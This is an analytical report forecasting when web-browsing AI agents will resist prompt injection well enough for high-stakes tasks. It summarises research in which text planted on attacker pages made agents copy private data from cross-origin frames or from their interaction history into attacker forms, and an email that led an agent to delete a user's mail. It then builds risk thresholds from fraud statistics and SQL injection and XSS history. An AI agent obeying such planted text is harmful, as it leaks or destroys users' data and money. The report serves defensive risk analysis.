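# Forecasting when autonomous web agents will be secure enough for high-stakes use

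## What web agents do and how a web page can hijack them

A web agent is an AI model that reads web pages and acts on them, by clicking, typing, sending or buying, to finish a task for its user. An agent planning a weekend away, for example, might compare trains, reserve a table and add the booking to the user's calendar. OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas and Perplexity's Comet are browsers with a built-in agent, Google has added its Gemini model to Chrome, and Anthropic's Claude works in Chrome as an extension. These agents usually work in the user's regular browser, where the user is already logged in to email, shops and perhaps a bank.

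Web agents read pages written by strangers, who can include text that diverts an agent from its task. Security researchers call this attack prompt injection. Whether a person can leave an agent alone with a payment, an administrator's account or a confidential file depends largely on how often the attack succeeds and how much damage it does. The forecast is about when that risk will be low enough for such uses.

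### The agent loop

Web agents work in a loop, which *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes in general terms. The agent observes the current page, picks a next step based on the task, applies that step to the live page, and observes the result. It stops when it has finished the task or can make no more progress.

Anthropic's *Browser use tool*, a guide for developers, gives an example of this loop. The user asks the agent to open a documentation site and explain how to get started. The model returns two requests, one to go to the address and one to read the page, and ordinary software carries them out in the browser. The software sends back a text list of the page's links, boxes and buttons, each with a reference number. The model can then request a click on item 2, the "Getting started" link. The software clicks it and returns the result, and the exchange continues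 until the model replies to the user in plain text.

The list in this example comes from the page's accessibility tree, a structured outline that browsers also supply to screen readers. Other agents work from screenshots, and the model gives the position of each click in pixels. OpenAI's *Computer use* guide describes a screenshot-based loop, with a new screenshot after each batch of actions. Many agents use both the outline and screenshots, because the outline gives the model a stable way to refer to buttons but often misses content such as a drawn chart or a frame from another site.

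Each turn also adds to a record that *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls the interaction history. It contains the user's instructions, everything the agent has observed, and the agent's own responses. An agent needs this history to compare hotels on different sites, for example. But the history puts the user's request and the text of every page into the same input, and what the agent read on one site stays available after it moves to the next.

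### How text on a page becomes an instruction

OpenAI tells developers that only direct instructions from the user count as permission, and that web pages, emails and documents never do. But nothing inside a language model enforces this rule. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the text so far, and it has no built-in division between instructions and data. Suppose a recruiter's system asks a model to score CVs, and one candidate has hidden an instruction to the model in their CV. The model may act on that instruction as if the recruiter had written it. This injection is called "indirect" because the candidate had no access to the recruiter's system and only wrote something that the system would later read.

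Developers train models to give injected instructions less weight, and they mark outside content to set it apart. Both measures make attacks less likely to succeed. People disagree about whether a complete fix is possible. In a blog post that Fortune (2025) quoted, OpenAI called prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

The planted text may be invisible to a human reader, for instance white letters on a white background, but it doesn't have to be. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the most effective real attacks have come to resemble social engineering, the manipulation that con artists use on people, and read like routine office correspondence. A filter then has to recognise a lie, often without the context that would expose it, which is much harder than finding suspicious commands.

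The user is the victim of an indirect prompt injection, whereas in jailbreaking the user tries to persuade the model to break its own rules.

### Carrying data between sites

*Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026), a University of Washington study, shows what an injection can do once it works. In late January and early February 2026, Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested seven browsers with built-in or added agents to see how the agents treat the same-origin policy, a rule browsers have applied since 1995 to stop websites from accessing each other's data.

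An origin is the combination of a page's scheme (http or https), host name and port number. Under the same-origin policy, a script on a page from one origin cannot read data that belongs to a page from another. This is why a person can have a hostile site open in one tab and a bank account in the next without the hostile site's scripts reading the account page. The policy also applies when one page displays another in a frame, as most pages with advertisements do. It restricts scripts but not users, who can still copy an account number from one tab and paste it into another. An agent fits neither category well, because it is software that reads and types much as a person would.

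In Roesner and Kohlbrenner's attack, a user opens a page that the attacker controls, and the page loads a frame from a second site that contains private information. The user asks the agent to summarize the page. The agent reads everything on display, including the private frame and text that the attacker has planted. The planted text contains instructions to put the private information in the summary and enter the summary in a form on the attacker's page. The agent does so, the form submits itself, and the attacker's server receives the data. The browser enforces its policy throughout, and no script crosses from one origin to the other, but the agent transfers the data between them.

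To test which agents could read across origins, the researchers built a page stating that a fictional Alice likes cats, with a frame from another origin stating that she likes horses. An agent that included horses in its answer had read the frame. Atlas in Agent Mode, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome, and Comet all did this. The agents in Brave, Edge and Firefox did not, and neither did Atlas outside Agent Mode. Atlas and Claude seemed to read only the parts of cross-origin frames that were visible on the screen. This suggests that they worked from screenshots, which include content from every origin visible in the tab.

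The complete theft worked only on Atlas, whether the hostile page was outside the frame or inside it. The second case is more worrying because many sensitive sites block other sites from embedding them, but a webmail page may well display a third-party ad.

The study does not estimate how often a real attacker would succeed, because the researchers did not try to write strong injections. They used a simplified one, and OpenAI declined their report because it lacked a full end-to-end injection. The models in Claude for Chrome, Comet and Chrome with Gemini all refused a naive attempt. The study does show that in these four browsers, the separation between websites was only as strong as the model's resistance to planted text. The products have since changed. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, for example, describes probes that screen web content before the model acts on it.

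Wang and colleagues found that the attack works without a frame. In their tests, the user first has the agent handle private information on one site, such as a shop or a pharmacy, and then visits a second site where an attacker has planted text. The agent takes the private data from its interaction history and writes it into the second site. All five agentic browsers they tested leaked data this way in some runs.

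Roesner and Kohlbrenner point out that, besides theft, a hijacked agent able to act on several sites could fill in and submit a form on a site the attacker does not control. They call this action forgery.

### Three conditions for serious harm

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", lists three conditions for an injection to become dangerous: the agent has access to private data, it reads content that an attacker could have written, and it can send information out. In the Washington attack, the private frame meets the first condition, the attacker's page the second, and the form the third.

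Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) widens the last condition to cover any ability to change things, and the private-data condition to cover sensitive systems. This makes sense because an agent can do harm without sending data out. In one of Anthropic's early tests, a malicious email posed as a request from an employer to tidy the mailbox, and the agent deleted the user's emails without asking.

Meta illustrates the rule with an email assistant that receives a spam message containing an injection. If the assistant reads mail only from trusted senders, it never sees the injection. If it has no access to the real inbox, it has no private email to leak. If it can write only to trusted recipients, or a person must approve each draft, the attacker doesn't receive the stolen data. Any one of these restrictions is enough to stop the theft. Some products already use similar restrictions. Anthropic's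 *Claude gets its own browser in Cowork* describes a separate browser that receives nothing from the user's own browser unless the user chooses to share it.

But valuable tasks tend to need all three. An agent that pays invoices has to read documents from outsiders, use the company's account, and move money. Meta's rule requires such an agent to be supervised, through a person's approval or some other reliable check. In this forecast, high-stakes deployment means that one hijacked task can cause large or irreversible loss and no human checks each action. The forecast is therefore about deployments that Meta advises against unless another reliable check replaces human approval.

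### What a test of an agent consists of

Evidence about the risk comes mostly from tests in which researchers deliberately attack an agent. A *scenario* consists of a task for the user, a site, a goal for the attacker, and a place where the attacker can write. An *attempt* is one try at hijacking the agent within a scenario. The distinction matters because a tester can make many attempts at the same scenario. For example, Anthropic gave its automated attacker 100 attempts per environment in one round of testing. Usage varies somewhat, and Anthropic's earlier tests had 123 test cases that represented 29 attack scenarios.

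For each attempt in *ANGLER*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) reset a simulated website, give the agent an ordinary task, introduce the attack, and let the agent run until it stops. A program then inspects the site, and the attack counts as a success only if the unauthorised change, such as a sent message or an altered setting, is present at the end. An agent's own report that all went well does not affect the result.

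A *static attack* is fixed in advance and replayed unchanged against every agent, while an *adaptive attack* changes in response to the target's behavior. Huang and colleagues' adaptive attacker cannot look inside the model, but after each run it receives feedback on how far the attack got, and it gives priority to reworking near misses. With the same number of runs, its average success rate across eight agents was 20.4%, against 15.2% for the non-adaptive version. These figures include attacks that tamper with the user's own instruction as well as attacks from hostile pages. Real attackers can adapt too, so a good result against old, fixed attacks may be a poor guide to how well an agent would resist them.

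*Safeguards* are protections outside the model, such as classifiers that scan incoming pages for injections, blocks on dangerous actions, and prompts that ask the user to confirm a purchase. Training a model to resist injections is not a safeguard here, because it changes the model. A product can still limit the damage when its model resists injections poorly, so a test result means little unless we know which safeguards were on.

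### Hijacking and ordinary mistakes

Agents also do harm without any attacker. Jiang and colleagues give an example from the Forbes homepage, where an advertisement can slide over the page while the model is working out where to click, so the click lands on the advertisement. Wang and colleagues asked an agent to summarise a page that contained a harmless frame from another site, and to post the summary on the same page. The agent copied the frame's private data into the summary every time. It made no such error when it visited two clean sites one after the other.

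A leak is just as bad for the user whether the agent made a mistake or was hijacked. This forecast concerns hijacking, in which a third party misleads the model, as OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* puts it. Mistakes should become rarer as models improve, and nobody is trying to cause them. An attacker, however, searches for a failure, repeats it once found, and looks for another when a developer fixes the first. A record of few accidents is therefore weak evidence of security. A borderline case is a hostile site that times its advertisement so that the agent clicks it by accident. This would be an attack, but it falls outside the forecast because the agent would not have obeyed a planted instruction.

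The forecaster first sets a threshold, a level of expected harm low enough to justify giving an agent a high-stakes task. The time older security flaws took to become rare after they were publicly described provides a base rate. Tests and field reports show how easily attackers can hijack agents now, and the forecaster estimates how much harm a successful injection can still do despite the limits around the model. The forecaster then uses all this to assign a probability to each period in which agents might first meet the threshold, and to the possibility that they never will. A scoring rule, chosen in advance, sets how to judge those probabilities once the outcome is known.

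## How low the risk must be before a high-stakes task is handed over

The threshold for a high-stakes task is a limit on residual risk, the expected harm that remains with all protections in place. For a single task, residual risk is the product of four factors:

expected loss = e × q × a × L

The chance that the agent encounters an attack during the task is e, and the chance that the attack hijacks the agent is q. The share of hijackings that get past safeguards not included in the test that produced q is a, and the loss from a hijacking that gets past them is L.

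### A worked example

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a $1,000 invoice. For illustration, let q be 2%, a be 0.5 and L be $1,000. If one task in 10,000 encounters an attack, the expected loss is 0.0001 × 0.02 × 0.5 × $1,000, or a tenth of a cent. That is 0.01 basis points, the unit payment firms usually use for such losses, where one basis point is a hundredth of a percent of the value paid.

Now suppose an attacker targets this user and makes sure the agent reads the planted text, perhaps by sending the invoice. Then e is 1, and the expected loss is $10, or 100 basis points.

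The agent is equally robust in both cases, so the whole 10,000-fold gap comes from e. Red-team tests cannot measure e because the testers supply the attacks. Anyone who calls an agent secure enough therefore has to say how often they expect attackers to reach it. A figure that is adequate for the average user may be useless to a company treasurer whom criminals are actively targeting.

Averages can also hide the people most at risk. Suppose agents make 10,000 payments of $1,000 each. One payment is targeted, each of the others has the background 1 in 10,000 chance of being attacked, and an attack succeeds 1% of the time. The targeted payment has an expected loss of $10, and the other 9,999 together also have an expected loss of about $10. The average expected loss is only 0.02 basis points of the amount paid, but half of the total falls on one payment.

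If a tester left the product's safeguards switched on, q already reflects them, so including them in a would count them twice. Also, q has to cover the whole task rather than one attempt, because an attacker who gets ten independent tries at 2% each has an 18% chance of succeeding at least once.

The loss L can be far larger than the payment. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, notes in *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) that the potential damage grows with the permissions a user grants. David C advises designers to assume the worst case, in which the attacker has direct access to every tool the agent can use. If the agent paying the $1,000 invoice can also empty an account holding $50,000, the expected loss at the background attack rate rises from 0.01 to 0.5 basis points of the payment.

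### Fraud rates in ordinary payments

Payment fraud is the most natural comparison because it involves money and deliberate attackers, and has good statistics. The European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank collect figures from payment firms across the European Economic Area. Their *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025) puts fraud at 3.3 basis points of the value of card payments in 2024. The rate was 9.1 basis points for remote card payments, such as online purchases, 0.7 for cards used in person, and about 0.1 for credit transfers, which are payments from one bank account to another. Worldwide, the Nilson Report's *Global Card Fraud Losses at $33 Billion* (2026) gives card fraud losses of $33.41 billion on $51.92 trillion of volume in 2024, or 6.4 basis points.

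With the inputs above, the agent would match the remote-card rate if it encountered an attack in about one of every 11 tasks, and the credit-transfer rate if it encountered an attack in one of every 1,000.

Payment systems operate with these rates, but no one has declared them acceptable for agents. Whether a rate is tolerable also depends on how large the losses are and who bears them. The average fraudulent card payment was €76, while the average fraudulent credit transfer was €2,155. Customers bore 38% of the losses from card fraud but around 85% of those from credit-transfer fraud. A user might accept 9 basis points on a card, where the bank often refunds the money, and reasonably refuse the same rate on bank transfers.

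European payment rules come closer to an official limit. They normally require strong customer authentication for online payments, in which the payer proves their identity in two independent ways, such as with a password and a phone. A payment firm may skip this step for payments it judges low-risk, but only while its fraud rate stays below a ceiling. For cards, the ceiling is 13 basis points on payments up to €100, 6 up to €250, and 1 up to €500. This exemption doesn't cover payments above €500. The EBA has confirmed that the ceiling applies only to the firm that wants to use the exemption. The chapter on *Exemptions from Strong Customer Authentication* defines the fraud rate as the value of fraudulent remote transactions divided by the value of all remote transactions of that type, including fraud where the firm recovered the money.

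This is a useful precedent because the exemption removes a check by the human payer, much as an unsupervised agent does. The permitted fraud rate also falls as the amount rises. But the rules depend on a firm having enough transactions to measure its fraud rate and being able to restore the check if the rate rises. A firm with only a few hundred agent payments could not tell a fraud rate of 1 basis point from one of 20.

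### Trained staff, safety engineering and reasonable cost

Another benchmark is how often trained employees fall for phishing messages, which try to trick them into clicking a link or revealing a password. For *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho and colleagues (2025) sent ten simulated campaigns to more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health over eight months. Failure rates ranged from 1.8% to 30.8% depending on the message, and trained staff failed only 1.7% less often than untrained staff.

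Clicking a phishing link usually isn't equivalent to being hijacked, so a q of 2% is less reassuring than a comparison with those figures suggests. An employee who clicks may still stop at the login page or ask a colleague before paying, while a hijacked agent may complete the theft within the same task. Phishing rates also measure failures given that a message arrives, so they should be compared with q rather than with a fraud rate, which already includes the chance of an attack.

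Safety engineers use much stricter limits. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels. For a system that rarely has to act, such as an emergency shutdown valve, level 1 allows between one failure in 10 and one in 100 of the times it is needed. Each further level is ten times stricter, so level 4 allows between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000. The safeguards in the worked example miss half of the hijackings that reach them, which falls well short of level 1. To apply the standard's limits, engineers must be able to estimate failure rates from tests and operating history, and the future must resemble that history.

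British safety law instead requires an organisation to keep reducing a risk until further reduction would cost grossly more than the benefit, a standard engineers call "as low as reasonably practicable". Britain's Health and Safety Executive considers an annual risk of death of about 1 in 1,000 the most that is tolerable for workers, and 1 in a million broadly acceptable.

For the invoice, this principle means comparing the expected loss with the cost of preventing it. Suppose a confirmation prompt takes 30 seconds of a person's time, worth 25 cents. For a targeted user, the prompt could avert most of a $10 expected loss, so leaving it out would be hard to justify. At the background attack rate, it costs 250 times the expected loss. Whether the prompt is worthwhile again depends on e, and also on whether the person reads it. The Frontier Model Forum warns that approvals users passively click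 through may create only an illusion of oversight.

### Attackers and random failures

Failure rates from safety engineering transfer poorly to agents because an agent's failures, unlike a valve's, can be timed to do the most harm. The numerical targets in IEC 61508 apply to random hardware failures, which come from wear and chance. For design errors and software bugs, the standard prescribes careful development methods instead. A bug causes a failure whenever its triggering input occurs, so its failure rate depends on how often that input occurs.

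Prompt injection is like a software bug in that attackers can repeat whatever works. If an agent obeys planted text on one page in 10,000, it will fail at that rate only if it meets pages at random. Redundancy also helps less against attackers. Two independent alarms that each miss 1% of fires will together miss one fire in 10,000, but an attacker can write a single text that gets past two filters.

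Attackers also move to wherever the money is, and the EBA and ECB figures show how fast this can happen even in mature systems. The value of fraudulent direct debits, payments that a company collects from a customer's account, rose from €36 million in 2023 to €112 million in 2024, although the number of such frauds fell by about 38%. Manipulating account holders into sending money accounted for 74% of credit-transfer fraud by value in 2024, up from 65% a year earlier. Strong authentication does little to stop this, because the account holder is the one making the payment.

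This makes payment fraud a better yardstick than a valve, since fraud rates already reflect attackers' efforts. But those efforts depend on what is worth attacking at the time. A low e for agents in 2026 may mean mainly that few of them handle money worth stealing. The Nilson Report's *Darwinium Fights Cyber Fraud from Generative AI* (2026) projected that the worldwide card-fraud rate had fallen again in 2025, but listed autonomous buying agents as a new factor. A forecaster who holds e constant while agents gain access to bank accounts will probably underestimate the risk.

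### One attack on many agents

Expected loss per task doesn't show whether many losses will happen at once. Thousands of users may run the same model behind the same safeguards, so text that hijacks one agent is likely to work on others. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, describes the equivalent in manufacturing, where a badly calibrated AI inspection system passes an entire defective production run, leading to thousands of identical claims instead of one.

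Suppose a million agents each make one $1,000 payment a day at the background attack rate of the worked example. The expected loss is $1,000 a day in total. If hijackings are independent, about one payment is stolen each day, a predictable loss that a provider can refund. Now suppose the only thefts happen on one day in 10,000, when an attacker plants text on a popular site and robs 10,000 users at once. The expected loss is still $1,000 a day, but it comes as a $10 million loss about once every 27 years.

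The two cases have the same average but call for very different precautions. In the clustered case, there is an 83% chance of no loss in the first five years, so a forecaster could learn little from a clean record. Even mild correlation can make the number of losses much more variable. If N tasks each have the same chance of a loss, and losses on any two tasks have correlation ρ, the variance of the number of losses is 1 + (N − 1)ρ times what it would be under independence. With a million tasks and a ρ of 0.001, the variance is about 1,000 times larger and the standard deviation about 32 times larger.

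Even if the average loss is acceptable, there must also be a limit on how much all users together can lose to one attack. A daily cap on payments, or a way to halt every agent within minutes, might remove most of the danger while barely changing the average loss.

### What insurers exclude and cover

Insurers have to make the same calculation, and a well-founded premium would serve as a public estimate of expected loss. But in 2026 they have little to base one on. Historical claims data on AI-driven losses is scarce, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). The actuary James Li adds in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* that agents leave thin audit trails and behave inconsistently, which makes it hard to tell what an agent did and why.

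Some insurers have responded by excluding the risk. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard policy forms in the United States, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. Jergler (2026) reports in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* that the broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury from a company's general liability policy. Another removes only cover for personal and advertising injury, and the third applies to injury and damage from products and completed work. According to Lyons, ISO defines generative AI as any trained machine-learning system that can create content or responses, including text and code. The models in web agents fit that definition.

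Some insurers use their own wording instead of ISO's. Independent Agent's *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* reports that some of their definitions name autonomous agents, and quotes a warning that such language could exclude any loss in which AI played a role. These exclusions may matter less for a hijacked payment, because general liability policies mainly cover injuries and damaged property. A company would more likely claim for stolen money under cyber or crime insurance.

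Claims Journal found that cyber insurers are mostly clarifying how their existing wording applies to AI. QBE, for instance, still pays when an AI-related event leads to a conventional cyber incident. Claims are harder to settle when an agent causes a loss through access that its owner deliberately gave it, because most policies are written for a specific security event such as a break-in. A prompt injection has elements of both cases, since there is a real attacker but the agent's credentials are valid. Some in the industry are also discussing exclusions for losses that a single model causes at many organisations at once, which is the clustered case above.

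Other insurers, including Armilla AI, Munich Re and AXA XL, offer policies for AI problems such as false output and underperforming models. Cowbell, a cyber insurer, has a policy for companies with revenues of $250 million to $1 billion that explicitly covers AI-related incidents, with limits of up to $10 million. In November it launched a separate liability policy for smaller firms that use AI agents (Rosanes, 2026, *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs*). AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents, comes with underwriting from the Lloyd's market (Stan, 2026, *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance*).

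Insurers' willingness to sell these policies is weak evidence that hijackings are rare, because a $10 million limit caps what an insurer can lose on one customer, however much the customer loses. Falling prices for high limits would be stronger evidence, if the insurers had seen several years of claims and did not exclude attacks on many customers at once.

### Absolute limits, human parity and refusal

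One way to choose a threshold is to fix an absolute limit, as the European payment rules do. Everyone can see the limit, and an agent either meets it or doesn't, but the number is hard to justify. A limit of 1 basis point might forbid an agent that saves a small firm hours of work each week, and permit one that exposes a pensioner to a small risk of ruinous theft. An absolute limit also requires an estimate of e, unless it applies to users whom an attacker has already targeted.

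Others would ask only that the agent do no worse than a person doing the same job. Refusing an agent that is safer than the clerk it would replace would increase total losses. People are fallible, and most of the money lost to credit-transfer fraud in Europe was lost because someone deceived the payer. Still, credit transfers lose only about 0.1 basis points of their value to fraud, so matching people on bank transfers is a demanding standard. The agent in the worked example would meet it at the background attack rate. It would miss it by a factor of 1,000 if every payment were targeted, but that comparison is unfair because fraudsters do not target every human payment either.

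A fairer test would use the same attacks on the agent and on trained staff. Even if the two did equally well, they would not be equally safe. A company's clerks differ from one another, and a trick that fools one may make the next suspicious, whereas copies of an agent share their weaknesses. An attacker can also rehearse against a copy of the agent for weeks without alerting anyone. Matching trained staff is a sensible minimum standard for the average loss, but it does not measure the risk of many losses at once.

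David C of the National Cyber Security Centre starts from the worst case instead. He expects some risk of prompt injection to remain whatever designers do, and if a system's security cannot tolerate that risk, it "may not be a good use case for LLMs" (large language models). This advice doesn't require an estimate of e, and it suits cases where a single failure would be ruinous.

The advice leaves open what counts as tolerable. Every bank tolerates some fraud, and a strict reader could use the same argument to keep human staff away from payments, since con artists can fool them too. The advice is most convincing when the loss L is so large, or so hard to reverse, that nobody would accept even a small and uncertain probability of it. A plausible example is the hijacking of an administrator's account that controls a hospital's records. His argument is not enough to justify refusing outright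 to hand over a $1,000 invoice.

### Three tiers of deployment

These positions are compatible if the threshold depends on what a hijacked agent could do. The tiers below classify a deployment by the agent's permissions, so an agent with access to a large account belongs in the top tier even when its task is a small purchase. Tier 1 is not high-stakes, so the forecast covers only tiers 2 and 3, in deployments where no human checks each action.

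The average limits are based on figures for payment fraud. Ten basis points is close to the European fraud rate for remote card payments, 1 is the highest fraud rate at which card payments of up to €500 can skip authentication, and 0.1 is roughly the fraud rate for credit transfers. Each limit caps the expected loss as a share of the amount a hijacked task could cost. For confidential records, the owner has to estimate that amount, including legal costs and harm to the people concerned.

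The limit for a targeted user applies to q × a, with e set to 1, so it does not depend on a guess about how common attacks are. In each tier, the two limits are equally strict when one task in ten meets an attack. If attacks are rarer, the targeted limit is stricter.

With q at 2% and a at 0.5, one in 100 targeted attacks succeeds against the agent in the worked example. That just meets the limit for tier 1, but a $1,000 invoice belongs in tier 2, where the agent's risk is ten times the limit. Its developer could meet the tier 2 limit by cutting q to 0.2%, or by adding safeguards that stop 95% of hijackings instead of half.

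The thresholds are illustrative, and no regulator or standards body has adopted them.

| Tier | What a hijacked task could cost | Highest average expected loss | Highest q × a for a targeted user | Further condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Up to about $100, refundable | 10 basis points | 1 in 100 | The provider refunds victims |
| 2. Serious | Up to about $10,000, perhaps beyond recovery, or one person's confidential records | 1 basis point | 1 in 1,000 | A provider or insurer has agreed to cover a single attack on many users |
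| 3. Critical | More than $10,000, control of an administrator's account, or many people's records | 0.1 basis points | 1 in 10,000 | Controls outside the model rule out any loss the owner could not bear; otherwise the owner does not use an agent |

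## How long SQL injection and cross-site scripting took to decline

The limits for high-stakes tasks determine how rare successful hijackings must become, and older security flaws provide some evidence of how long that will take. If a forecaster can date both a flaw's first public description and the point at which it became rare, the time between them is one data point for a base rate.

The history of SQL injection and cross-site scripting is a sensible starting point for the forecast. In both, as in prompt injection, a system treats text from a stranger as an instruction. Both affected much of the web, and security researchers have kept records of them for more than 25 years. Their history is only a starting point because David C calls the comparison between prompt injection and SQL injection "dangerous".

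### Four milestones

When people say the software industry "fixed" a flaw, they may mean any of four events, which can be decades apart. *Public description* happens when someone publishes how the flaw works. A *complete fix* exists once someone has found a method that prevents the flaw wherever a developer applies it correctly. The fix is *on by default* when common tools apply it unless the developer deliberately bypasses it. *Low incidence* comes when the flaw falls below a stated level on a stated measure.

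Only low incidence shows users that the danger has shrunk. The other events, such as the discovery of a complete fix, are easier to date and help explain a delay. The delay was at least partly a research problem if nobody knew a complete fix for years, while adoption was slow if the flaw stayed common after developers had the fix.

### SQL injection and the parameterised query

Most websites keep their data in a database and retrieve it with commands in a language called SQL. Suppose a library's website lets readers search for books by author. A reader types "Austen", and the site's program pastes the name into a command:

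`SELECT title FROM books WHERE author = 'Austen'`

This works until someone searches for O'Brien. The database takes the apostrophe as the end of the name, reads the remaining letters as part of the command, and returns an error. In SQL injection, an attacker exploits the same flaw by typing text that the database will run as a command, such as one that lists every borrower's address.

A parameterised query prevents this by sending the command and the name separately. The program first sends a template with a placeholder:

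`SELECT title FROM books WHERE author = ?`

The database interprets this command before it receives any name. The program then supplies "O'Brien" as the value of the placeholder, and the database compares the whole string, including the apostrophe, with the authors in its table. Nothing the reader types can change the command, because the database has already interpreted it. Programmers also call the template a prepared statement.

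The alternative is to clean the input by removing or altering dangerous characters before pasting it in. *Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems* (2024), a joint alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI, describes such techniques as brittle, hard to enforce at scale and often possible to bypass.

Parameterised queries have limits too. A placeholder can stand for a value but not for the name of a table or column, so a site that lets readers choose how to sort their results has to pick the column from a fixed list. The method also removes the flaw only from the queries it covers, so a single forgotten query can still expose the database.

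### SQL injection from 1998 to 2025

The earliest well-known public description of SQL injection is in *NT Web Technology Vulnerabilities*, an article by the hacker rain.forest.puppy in issue 54 of the magazine Phrack, dated 25 December 1998. It explains that Microsoft's database software would run a second command that a web visitor had attached to the first. A colleague of the author had told Microsoft, which, according to the article, replied that this was not a problem.

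The same article already contains the essentials of the fix. It recommends handling quote marks carefully and checking that numbers are numbers, but its top recommendation is to store the commands on the database server and pass the visitor's input to them as parameters. Some programmers had the necessary tool even earlier, since Java's standard database interface included prepared statements in 1997. The complete fix for SQL injection was therefore available by the time the attack was publicly described, and the later delay was entirely due to slow adoption.

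Common tools were slow to adopt prepared statements. MySQL, the free database behind many small websites, gained them in 2004, according to CISA and the FBI. PHP, the language many of those sites used, added support for them in 2004 and 2005. Django, a web framework that appeared in 2005, sent values as parameters unless the developer wrote SQL by hand. But PHP kept its older MySQL functions, which accepted only a finished command as one string, until version 7 in December 2015. One could therefore reasonably date "on by default" anywhere from 2005, based on new frameworks, to 2015, based on the most popular older tool.

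PHP also had an incomplete default defense called magic quotes, which automatically put a backslash before each quote mark in incoming data. It didn't protect numeric values, which SQL commands don't enclose in quote marks, a gap rain.forest.puppy had described in a Microsoft product in 1998. Server administrators could also switch the feature off, so a program that relied on it could be safe on one machine and vulnerable on another. PHP's developers advised against it from 2009 and removed it in 2012. A forecaster who had accepted magic quotes as the default fix would have dated the milestone several years too early.

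David C places the peak of SQL injection attacks around 2010, about 12 years after the Phrack article and at least five after the better tools arrived. By then a great many websites depended on SQL, and few were protected against injection. He writes that a decade of breaches then led to better defaults, and that the flaw is now rarely seen in websites. heise's *Awareness for Web Security* agrees that the flaw is far less widespread than in the 1990s and 2000s. Penetration testers, whom companies pay to break into their systems, also see the effect of the better defaults. According to NVISO's *OWASP Top 10 2025* (2026), developers who use modern frameworks almost have to make an extra effort to introduce the flaw.

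The remaining cases can still be very damaging. In 2023, the Clop ransomware gang used a SQL injection flaw in MOVEit, a file-transfer program, to take data from thousands of companies. The gang may have made up to $100 million, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA and FBI Urge Renewed Effort to Eliminate SQL Injection Flaws*. An average hides clustered losses like this one, where a single flaw exposed all of a product's users together.

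The MOVEit attacks prompted CISA and the FBI to issue a joint alert in March 2024. The agencies urged software executives to order formal reviews of their code for SQL injection, and noted that others had called the flaw "unforgivable" since at least 2007. They still thought it necessary to ask manufacturers to use prepared statements, which had been available in MySQL for twenty years.

### Why cross-site scripting is harder to fix

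Websites constantly show one user's text to others, for instance in comments, usernames and product reviews. A web page is also text, which mixes visible words, layout instructions and small programs called scripts. If a site copies a comment containing a script into a page unchanged, the browser of anyone who views the page will run the script. The browser treats the script as part of the site, so the same-origin policy doesn't stop it from reading what the viewer sees on that site and acting under the viewer's login. Security researchers call this cross-site scripting, or XSS.

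The basic defence is escaping, which means replacing characters that have a special meaning with codes that make the browser display them instead of treating them as instructions. The right code depends on where in the page the text appears, as the apostrophe in O'Brien shows. The apostrophe is harmless in visible text, where the main character to escape is the angle bracket that opens a tag. If the name is a button's label inside a tag, the apostrophe can end the label early, so the program must write it as an HTML code. Inside a script, it can end a string of text, but browsers don't decode HTML codes there, so the program must put a backslash in front of it. In a web address, it becomes `%27`.

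The name can also appear in a script inside a button's tag. The program then has to escape it for the script first and for the tag second, because the browser undoes the escaping in reverse order. Links need a further check because some kinds of address run as scripts even though they contain no special characters.

XSS has no real equivalent of the parameterised query. A program can send a database the command and the value separately, but a server normally sends the browser a single text that contains both. Developers must therefore escape outside text correctly everywhere it enters a page, which may be thousands of places on a large site.

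### Cross-site scripting from 2000 to 2025

The name "cross-site scripting" became widely known through *Malicious HTML Tags Embedded in Client Web Requests*, an advisory that the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University issued with four US government bodies on 2 February 2000. Discussion sites had long guarded against malicious tags in their users' messages. The advisory warned that many other sites overlooked a less obvious route, in which an attacker hides a script in a link and the site sends it back to the person who clicks.

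CERT had received no reports of attacks when it published the advisory. The next day, a reader forwarded it to the security mailing list Bugtraq and asked whether the flaw could be anything more than an annoyance. In 2005 the first XSS worm spread through a social network by copying itself from profile to profile.

The advisory said that users could protect themselves by turning off scripts, though they would lose features they wanted, and that only web developers could remove the flaw. It recommended that developers permit only characters known to be safe and check them while generating the page, because removing dangerous characters from the input left several risks open. The CERT Coordination Center's companion guide, *Understanding Malicious Content Mitigation for Web Developers*, set out the steps.

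The year 2000 is therefore a fair date for the complete fix to XSS in pages that a server builds. But scripts in the browser began to build more of each page, and in 2005 the researcher Amit Klein described a form of XSS in which the site's own script inserts the attacker's text. Escaping on the server doesn't prevent this, because the text may never pass through the server. A forecaster who had recorded the fix as complete in 2000 would have had to reopen the question in 2005.

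Automatic escaping came first to templates, the page outlines into which a server inserts names, comments and other text. Two popular web frameworks began escaping all inserted text by default, Django with version 1.0 in 2008 and Ruby on Rails with version 3 in 2010. They mostly applied the same HTML escaping everywhere, which is wrong inside a script or a web address. By 2012, Google's Go language had a template library that selects the right escaping for each place based on the surrounding page. React, released by Facebook in 2013, treats inserted text as text even when a script in the browser builds the page. All of these tools have a way to insert raw HTML, because some sites need it, and a developer who uses it carelessly reintroduces cross-site scripting.

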